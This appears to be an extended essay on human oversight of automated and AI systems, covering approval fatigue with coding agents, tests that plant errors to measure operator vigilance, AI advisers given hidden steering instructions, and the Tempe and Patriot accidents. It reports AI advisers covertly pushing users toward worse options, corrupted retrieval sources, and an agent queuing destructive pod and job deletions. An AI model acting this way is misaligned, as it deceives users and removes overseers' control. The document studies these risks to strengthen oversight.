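Colonoscopy is also a mild case of the skill loss Bainbridge described. The doctor still steers the camera and watches the screen, so she practises most of the skill with or without AI. A nurse who only confirms scores, or a programmer who no longer writes code, loses far more practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI degrades the abilities that oversight requires. This is plausible, but for AI agents much of their evidence comes from users' own reports and studies of other tasks. One such study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not show that they would miss more errors.

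The standard remedy is regular work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people who oversee agents, and also suggest moving them between assisted and unassisted versions of a task.

Unaided work leads to more errors if the software is good. Suppose a nurse sees 800 patients a month and misjudges 8% of them when she works alone but 5% with the software. If she handles one patient in ten unaided, the department can expect 2.4 extra errors a month. She could avoid some of these by judging those 80 patients herself first, then checking the software's score before she sends anyone to the waiting room. This is the same judge-first rule, used here as practice. Schlicker and colleagues also think it might preserve skill, though they did not test this.

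Practising on old cases with known outcomes puts no patient at risk, and the cases can include emergencies that a nurse might otherwise meet once in several years. The equivalent in an industrial plant is a simulator. Bainbridge wrote that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to include general ways of working out what is wrong. This training costs most where the automation works best, because operators who rarely have to step in get almost no practice on the job.

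### Approving what agents do

People who supervise AI agents face these problems at a much faster pace. A coding agent can ask its user to approve dozens or hundreds of actions in a day. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which people keep approving actions but stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. That alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let practically any command run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

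Anthropic tested how well 1,053 paid testers paid attention to permission requests during a coding session. Partway through the session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

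The company used these results to justify making the automatic check its default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own work at stake, and developers might be more careful with their own files. A full comparison would also need to count how often the check blocks harmless commands, since a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

Even so, the figures are hard to dismiss, and fatigue explains only part of them. People who had seen few requests still missed about five in six dangerous commands, so sending fewer requests would not be enough. The testers also added little to the automatic check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

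Users are much less compliant when the agent shows them a plan than when it requests permission, and Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans. They probably reject many of these because they want something different, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, a plan describes something the user understands and cares about, while a permission request may show a line of code whose effects she would have to work out.

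Interruptions are another measure of how people supervise agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 that compared new and experienced users. The share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically rose with experience from about 20% to over 40%, while interruptions rose from 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. It is unclear whether they supervise better or worse, because the studies do not establish how many turns needed an interruption.

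*SWE-chat* also found that code left entirely to the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and the agent wrote together. People may leave different kinds of work to an agent, so the gap may not be due to supervision alone.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. When one of them spotted a mistake and tried to redirect the agent, the correction failed, and he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers did most of their checking afterwards, and they took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was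 right, skimmed the summary of changes, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Some of these shortcuts are reasonable. Reading test results is much faster than reading code, though several developers pointed out that it is only as reliable as the tests. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is harder to defend, because that is where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer had reviewed every line of a feature he released and said they "looked legit", but he had not known the programming language a month earlier.

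### Fewer and better decisions

An approval scheme has to direct people's attention to decisions where it can affect the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and batch review, in which a person checks a group of finished actions at once.

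Suppose an agent tidies a clinic's appointment book in 120 actions. It opens records, drafts letters, moves appointments, sends eight letters and deletes two duplicate files. An office worker who spends half a minute checking each action needs an hour, and she will probably stop reading long before the end. The clinic could instead let the agent read and draft freely, require her approval before it sends a letter or deletes a file, and show her all the moved appointments together at the end. She would then have ten actions to decide on in advance and one longer review. In the review, she might also notice a problem she would have missed in separate requests, such as three patients booked into the same slot.

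Batch review suits only actions that someone can undo. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a review at the end of the session would have come too late. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

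A batch can also be too big to review properly, and corrections make this worse. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after every fix they had to review the whole output again, because the agent might have changed something else. Showing reviewers only what has changed since their last review would save much of that work. The list of changes should come from comparing the files, because an agent's own summary may leave some out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking such summaries against the raw record of actions.

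The *Singapore Consensus* would let organisations relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible, but a clean record can hide a rare failure. An agent that has taken 300 actions without an error could still have an error rate of up to 1%, or ten errors a day if it takes 1,000 actions daily. After seeing no errors, its supervisor will also have come to regard checking as a waste of time.

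Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approval can also affect the agent. If the agent's developer trains the next version on what users approved, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is a prediction, not a finding. They suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, and asking approvers at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval rests on. They also want organisations to assign approval to people who have the expertise to evaluate the agent's output. Under this rule, the developer working in an unfamiliar programming language would have asked a colleague who knew it to approve the code.

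## Testing whether operators catch errors

A hospital can give its triage nurses breaks, practice without the software and fewer decisions to review, and still not know how many wrong scores they approve. It probably already has staff surveys, a log of completed reviews and a count of changed scores, but none of these measures that number.

### Surveys, sign-offs and override counts

People can rate a system highly while it makes their decisions worse. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. One group had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had a hidden instruction that awarded it 100 points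 if the user chose a particular worse option, 50 for any other worse option and none for the best. A third group's adviser had the same kind of instruction and a set of manipulation tactics.

*PNAS* published the final version in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. The hidden instruction made the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times as high, but most people still called the adviser helpful, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

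| Adviser | Called helpful for purchases | Called helpful for personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden instruction | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden instruction and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The ratings were somewhat informative, since they were mostly lower for the misleading advisers. But a hospital has no neutral version of its software to compare against, and would probably be satisfied with 87%. Comments may be more informative than ratings. In the purchase scenarios, 13% and 29% of the people with misleading advisers mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, while nobody with the neutral adviser did.

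The choices were hypothetical, the participants were not professionals, and the researchers decided which option was best. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided the last problem by offering two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing that fund by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered the better fund's share by almost 30. Presenting the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken its influence.

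People were also no less satisfied with worse results in an Anthropic experiment where AI agents bargained for them. People with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

Asking operators how much the system influenced them is no better. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had altered. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted the prices had influenced them, while most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

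Completing a review does not mean the reviewer caught the errors. Even among the MIDAS fraud accusations that Michigan's staff had reviewed, 44% were wrong.

Override counts mix good changes with bad ones. Suppose two nurses each review 1,000 scores, 50 of which are wrong, and each changes 50 scores, so both have an override rate of 5%. The first corrects all 50 wrong scores and leaves no errors. The second changes 50 correct scores and leaves 100 errors, the original 50 plus 50 new ones.

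### Recording three answers

To tell these nurses apart, the hospital has to record, for each test case, the nurse's judgement before she sees the score, the software's score, and her final decision. It also needs the right answer, either from what later happened to the patient or from senior nurses who have not seen the score.

Suppose that a department tests its nurses on 1,200 cases and the software is wrong on 60 of them.

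| First judgement | Software | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 970 | 970 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 170 | 136 | 34 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The over-reliance rate is how often the nurse switched to a wrong answer when she was right at first and the software was wrong. Here it is 7 out of 50 cases, or 14%. The under-reliance rate is how often she ended with a wrong answer when she was wrong at first and the software was right. Here it is 34 out of 170 cases, or 20%.

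Some researchers define over-reliance as accepting any wrong output. By that definition the rate would be 25%, because the nurses missed 15 of the 60 errors. The narrower definition is more useful to a manager because it leaves out cases where the person was wrong before seeing the output. That was true of eight of the 15 missed errors, so a warning about trusting the software could have helped with seven at most. For the other eight, the nurses needed better information about the patient or more clinical training.

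The nurses corrected 138 wrong judgements and changed seven right ones to wrong. Their accuracy rose from 85% to 95.9%, while the software alone would have scored 95%. Most of the remaining errors came from under-reliance, which a test that measures only blind acceptance would miss. Under-reliance can be a serious problem. In the radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, described in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the AI outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, but the radiologists often overrode its confident predictions.

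Nurses ordinarily see the score straight away, so asking for a first judgement changes their task. The hospital should skip that step in a random half of the cases and compare detection rates. People also change their minds without any advice, so nurses should reconsider a few cases with no score on the screen. If they abandon 5% of their correct judgements in those cases, the software did not cause the whole 14%.

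### Choosing which errors to plant

The software's own errors are too rare, and too often unknown, to make a good test. Testers therefore plant known errors in the work.

How often errors appear in a test affects the result. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test in which every second score is wrong will therefore make nurses look far more watchful than they are on an ordinary night. But if only one case in 100 contains an error, the hospital needs 6,000 cases to include 60 errors. Spreading the errors over many people helps. Anthropic showed each of its 1,053 testers a single dangerous command, which kept errors rare for each person and still gave a large sample.

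The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. In triage, that means wrong but plausible scores for ordinary-looking patients, some with high confidence and a fluent explanation. Some errors should be omissions, such as a sepsis alarm that fails to go off. Testers should plant errors on night shifts and busy days too.

Errors can also come from the system's sources. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an experiment with a language model that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers corrupted some of the documents and instructed the model to present the evidence misleadingly. This lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and the accuracy of AI agents deciding on people's behalf by up to 28. A company whose staff rely on such a system could test them by adding an outdated price list to its documents and checking who notices.

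An experiment that starts with prepared inputs also leaves out part of the operator's job. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, distinguish experiments in which doctors read stored images from live scanning, where the operator chooses which images the AI receives. Nurses likewise type in the patient's pulse and complaint. Some test cases should begin with an actor or a mannequin, so that the test includes mistakes in what the nurse enters into the software.

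The hospital should report results separately by operator experience and case difficulty. The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. An average over all 50 could easily have hidden this.

### Slow decline and unaided work

Testing whether operators notice that the whole system is getting worse requires an error rate that rises gradually, as in Schlicker and colleagues' heart sound experiment, rather than single planted errors. A hospital could use a milder rise over several simulated shifts, for example from 5% to 8% and then 15%. It should record who reports a problem before being asked, and how many wrong scores got through by then. Some nurses should work the same shifts with a constant error rate, to show how often people report a decline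 that isn't happening.

The team that watches the software's statistics should take this test too. If neither the nurses nor that team notices a rise to 15%, the hospital has no protection against it.

The hospital also needs to know how well its nurses would do without the software. Li and Wang recommend comparing the existing diagnostic process with the same process plus AI, including the decisions that follow. The first judgements in the table are only a rough substitute, since a nurse who knows that a score is coming may think less hard.

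Random assignment gives a fairer comparison. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared security analysts working with and without a Microsoft agent that sorts reports of suspicious emails. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. This is good evidence that the agent helped, but analysts could make gains like these and still accept most of the agent's mistakes, so a buyer would also need to test them with planted errors.

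Averages can also hide harm to people who would have chosen well without advice. The University of Bayreuth (2026) quotes Greubel as saying that biased advice can turn even these people away from the best option.

### What 45 out of 60 means

The nurses in the example caught 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%. With another 60 errors they might have caught 41 or 49. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

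(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *r* is the observed rate (0.75), *n* is the number of errors (60) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives about 63% to 84%.

If the department sees 10,000 patients a year and the software is wrong on 5% of them, the software makes 500 errors a year. If operators catch 75% of these, 125 reach patients. Across the interval for the detection rate, that number ranges from about 80 to 185.

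The nurses also introduce errors. They overrode 34 of the 1,140 correct scores (3%), which comes to roughly 280 errors a year. The best estimate is therefore about 410 errors a year with review and 500 without it. Both rates are uncertain, and a rough 95% range for the effect of review runs from 200 fewer errors to 20 more, so even with 1,200 cases and a respectable detection rate, the test does not quite show that this review passes the break-even point.

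Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side takes roughly 290 planted errors. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests, because the calculation assumes the 60 errors are independent, but some nurses are better at catching errors than others.

A test of this size is too small to rank individuals. If ten nurses each review six errors, one who catches all six could have a true detection rate as low as 61%, and one who catches three could have a rate as high as 81%.

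The calculation assumes that the hospital knows how often its software is wrong, which it may not. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed estimating the number of errors in computer programs by planting known ones. Suppose that over three months of live work, nurses catch 45 of 60 planted errors and also correct 90 real ones. If real errors are as hard to catch as planted ones, those 90 are 75% of the total. The software then made about 120 real errors, of which about 30 reached patients. Using the interval for the detection rate, the estimate of errors that reached patients ranges from 17 to 53.

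Real errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones, because the information that misled the software may mislead the nurse too. If the nurses caught only half of the real errors, 90 reached patients. Taking the planted errors from the software's known past mistakes makes the estimate more realistic, but somebody noticed those mistakes, so they may still be easier to catch than the others.

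### Planting errors in live work

Operators know when they are in a simulation, so the most realistic test takes place during ordinary work. Airports have tested screeners this way for decades, using software that inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software displays a message saying the weapon was not real.

This is safe because the bag is harmless, so a miss hurts nobody. A false low score for a real patient with chest pain could harm the patient if the nurse accepts it. The hospital could program the software to restore the correct score as soon as the nurse accepts the false one, but then the patient's safety depends on that program working. Testers should use invented patients for the most dangerous errors, in a simulation or on a training screen. They can plant errors in live work when there is time to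 remove them before they take effect, as with benefit payments that go out the next day. When testing oversight of an AI agent, the tester can replace a proposed command with a dangerous one and block that command whatever the user clicks.

Even a harmless planted error can cause problems. A nurse who spends three minutes on an invented patient keeps a real one waiting, so the hospital should suspend live tests when the department is overcrowded. Nurses must also treat every suspicious score as real, because someone who thinks "that's probably the test" may ignore a real emergency. Testers have to log each planted error, delete it from patients' records and keep it out of the data used to train the next version of the AI.

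Operators should know that tests take place, though not when. In 2021, the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed changes to see whether they would catch the flaws. The researchers said they had kept the flawed code out of Linux. The maintainers were furious at being experimented on and banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

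Telling people about the tests may make them more careful, in which case the measured detection rate applies only while the tests continue, which is a good reason to continue them. The hospital should show nurses what they missed straight afterwards and use the results to improve the job, not to discipline people. Six errors per nurse are also too few to judge individuals fairly, since each nurse's result would depend largely on luck.

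### Judgement calls

Some decisions have no right answer to compare with the operator's, such as an analyst's choice between two sound methods. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, point out that the usual measures of over-reliance and under-reliance assume a correct answer. They measured influence by randomly choosing which option an AI agent would favour. If people make up their own minds, their choices should match the agent's half the time.

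Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents this October 2026 trial as a test of whether experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent does the rest. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to study an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. During the study, they made four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists them: how to measure productivity (per hectare or per dollar spent), how to compare farms, which farms to cover, and whether large farms should count for more. For each choice, a hidden instruction told the agent which option to argue for. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data were clearly against it.

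The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because some choices would have matched anyway. The share choosing a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, analysts would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those matched the agent by chance.

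KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who already had a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

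The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its assigned side shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the sides it had taken on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that an operator who reviews only the conclusion may be too late to affect it.

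When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The 15% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because people convinced by an argument naturally cite the argument rather than its source. But a manager who reads such an explanation cannot tell whether the analyst considered the alternative.

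The trial has limits. It used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Seventeen people started before the researchers registered their analysis plan. The agent was also instructed to take sides, which is not ordinarily the case, but without such instructions it still picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same agent, they may reach the same conclusion and mistake that for independent confirmation.

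Analysts who worked without AI did worse in other ways. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the analysts may have differed in skill or effort. The gap is still large, though, and the trial is not a good argument for taking the agent away. The analysts seem to have produced sounder work with it while making fewer of the choices themselves. That matters little if the organisation only needed correct code, but it is a failure if the organisation wanted the analysts' own judgement about what to measure, which it mostly didn't get.

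An organisation can use the same method on its own staff, and the test does little harm because either option is defensible. It can also test remedies. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view first. If people's choices then match the agent's assigned side 60% of the time instead of 86%, the remedy is working.

### Retesting and stopping

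The hospital should run the first test before the system affects anyone. It should repeat the test after about three months, because nurses who are new to the software have not yet seen the long run of correct scores that leads people to stop checking. It should also test again after every update and whenever the screen, staffing or patients change.

Between these tests, five planted errors a week add up to 60 in twelve weeks. Comparing one quarter with the next would reveal a fall in the detection rate from 75% to 50%, but a fall to 65% could easily be due to chance. To see smaller changes, the hospital has to combine data from several quarters.

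Before seeing any test results, the organisation should decide which ones will stop the deployment, because afterwards a detection rate just below the minimum will look close enough.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Nurses with the software make more serious errors than nurses without it | Stop using the software |
| Nurses cannot correct a dangerous error before it takes effect | Do not let the software act on such cases |
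| The test has not shown the required detection rate for dangerous errors | Do not start, or return those cases to unaided work |
| A simulated decline goes unreported until it has passed the agreed limit | Do not start until automatic monitoring detects it |
| Review adds more harm than it removes | Change the review, and suspend the software if it is not safe without one |

Stopping at the first missed error would be a poor rule, because it would reward hospitals for testing less. If nurses catch 98% of dangerous errors, a test with 60 of them has a 70% chance of including at least one miss. Requiring a minimum catch rate works better, but takes more evidence than people expect. To show with 95% confidence that nurses catch at least 90% of dangerous errors, they must catch all 29 in a test with 29 errors, or at least 45 in a test with 46.

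## What the organisation must do that the technology cannot

A hospital may have decided which test results will make it stop using its triage software, but someone must still have the authority to order the stop, and must use it even when stopping is expensive. Better software cannot give anyone that authority. A more accurate model leaves nurses fewer errors to catch, and a good confidence score shows them where to look, but managers must still decide whether to put a second nurse on the night shift, whether nurses may hold up the queue while they check, and whether to protect them from a reprimand when they report a near miss. Managers also decide whether to deploy the system at all.

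In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that human review is only nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Technology can provide much of the evidence, but time and authority have to come from the employer. The paper offers a framework but no new measurements. A fatal crash in Arizona illustrates the point better, because the company had installed cameras to watch its operators but rarely looked at the recordings.

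### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for nearly a third of it.

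| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects the woman but does not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and holds back hard braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

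The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It also blamed the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Further factors were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

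### Leveson's method, step by step

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), looks beyond the last person who could have prevented such an accident. It treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and rules have to keep a process within safe limits, and accidents happen when they fail to do so, even if no part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, and the cars would not start at the dock, even though every component had worked as its designers intended.

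STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis based on this model. Engineers are supposed to use it while designing a system, and Leveson has a separate method, CAST, for analysing accidents that have already happened. Applying STPA to the Tempe crash therefore illustrates the method with the benefit of hindsight.

**The organisation must name the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, here a death or injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "the test car does not keep a safe distance from people on the road". Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, that the car must keep that distance. If the car does get too close, a second constraint requires that something detect this and limit the harm. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a component at this stage, and list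 "operator is distracted" among the causes that people mistake for hazards. An analysis of Tempe that began with the distracted operator would probably not have looked beyond her.

**Draw who controls whom, and with what feedback.** In simplified form, the control structure in Tempe looked like this:

| Controller | What it controlled | Means of control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Uber's testing | Permission to test, with few conditions | It asked for no safety plan |
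| Uber's managers | Supervisors and operators | Staffing, rules, hours | Mainly reports of violations |
| Supervisors | Operators | Coaching and discipline | Camera recordings, which they rarely watched |
| Operator | The car | Steering and brakes | The road and a tablet |
| Driving software | The car | Steering and brakes | Cameras, radar and laser sensors |

**Find the unsafe control actions.** For each controller, the analyst asks how an action, or the lack of one, could lead to the hazard. STPA distinguishes four types:

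| Type | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | Supervisors do not check the operator's recordings |
| An action creates the hazard | Uber disables the car's built-in emergency braking |
| An action comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator steers 0.02 seconds before impact |
| An action lasts too long or stops too soon | The software holds back hard braking for a full second |

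The organisation must trace the causes of unsafe commands. Every controller acts on a process model, its picture of the state of whatever it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, so the computer turned off the thrusters in mid-air, which would have been right if the craft had been on the ground.

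Uber's driving software also could not detect that the woman was crossing. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If a crash had become unavoidable by the end of that second, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

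Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The braking system already in the car would therefore probably have saved her life, but Uber had chosen to rely on the operator instead.

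The managers also misunderstood the situation. About five months before the crash, they had cut the crew from two people to one, reasoning that a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. Supervisors usually checked recordings only after someone reported a violation, and the company had removed the person most likely to see the phone and report it.

Uber knew that pedestrians might jaywalk. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. An STPA done in 2017 would have examined this hazard together with the software's failure to allow for it and the lack of operator monitoring. That is a good argument for the method, although hindsight makes any analysis look better.

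Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons STPA found all the causes that older methods found and more, and took less time and money. They developed or teach the method, so a buyer should also want independent comparisons. A company also cannot leave the analysis to a language model alone. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated needed an expert to correct them.

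Even so, the operator's conduct was not an innocent lapse, because she had started the show before the trip, against a rule that could get her fired. Who should bear the blame is partly a legal question, but punishing her would not have changed the braking software or made supervisors watch the next operator's recordings.

### Patriot and Aegis

Organisations can also influence how far people rely on a machine that is working normally. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down without a human order, while a person watches and can stop the system. Kahn and colleagues trace the Army's bias towards the machine partly to its guidance from 2002, which made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Critics said crews trained with rote drills and got little practice in judgement.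 Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

In 2003, Patriot crews in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved an attack on a target the system had misidentified. Training and doctrine had taught crews to react fast and trust the system.

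On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. This caution did not prevent the worst Aegis accident, in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported that it was descending like an attacker.

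The manual dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. The two services also had different jobs, and a handful of accidents cannot show whose policy was safer. Still, the comparison suggests that a hospital cannot predict from software's specification how its nurses will come to rely on it.

### The case against procurement

*Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, instead traces both accidents to the way the military bought its software, years before any crew used it. Contractors followed a "waterfall" process, in which they wrote the requirements, then built, tested and delivered the system. Operators tried the system near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive.

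While RCA was developing Aegis in the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, argued for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so controllers in combat had to subtract altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. The official report on the *Vincennes* is 153 pages long and mentions the captain over 70 times, but never mentions RCA.

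The Patriot's difficulty in telling friend from foe had already appeared in training exercises, and a review board was later puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Three of the system's 12 engagements in the 2003 war were friendly-fire incidents. In the 1991 war, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its timing drifted when it ran for too long without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

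Hindsight may have affected some of this evidence, including Jaffe's recollections. But government auditors interviewed people about Aegis testing before the *Vincennes* accident, and they too found serious limitations. Test crews could often guess when a simulated threat would appear and from which direction. *Machine Failing* gives only one example of the alternative, software that the US Air Force developed in short cycles and used in the 2021 Kabul airlift.

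Procurement explains the missing display better than training does, because training cannot add a number to a screen. It does not explain why Patriot crews approved targets so readily, which fits the account by Kahn and colleagues better. The two explanations are compatible in STAMP, where the developer and the purchasing office also count as controllers. In practice, a hospital should let nurses try the triage software on a busy shift before signing the contract, which should require the supplier to fix the problems they find.

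### Seven organisational controls

Uber's changes after the crash cover most of the usual organisational controls, but they are weak evidence that any one of them works, because the company changed the software, braking, staffing, training and supervision together. It also resumed testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so a lack of deaths afterwards would prove little.

After the crash, Uber cut the time an operator could spend in the driver's seat from up to ten hours a day to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and put a second person back in the car. Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented the crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and investigators found no sign of fatigue. The second person is a more plausible safeguard, and the NTSB considered removing that person a loss of protection. In Skitka's experiment, however, pairs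 monitored no better than people working alone. Uber gave its two operators separate main duties and trained them to communicate, which may help keep each from leaving the work to the other.

The organisation must protect time for review. If 300 patients a day each need two minutes of checking, the hospital needs ten hours of nursing time a day, and a manager who allows only four is choosing to leave most scores unchecked. Siddique expects managers to make similar cuts in safety engineering once they see an AI draft an analysis in minutes. In his model, the share of hazards that engineers find falls in proportion to a time factor, so engineers who would find 80% with enough time find 60% if the factor is 0.75. The factor is assumed, so the result is not a measured loss. The hospital can measure its own loss by comparing the share of errors nurses catch when they have different amounts of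 time per case.

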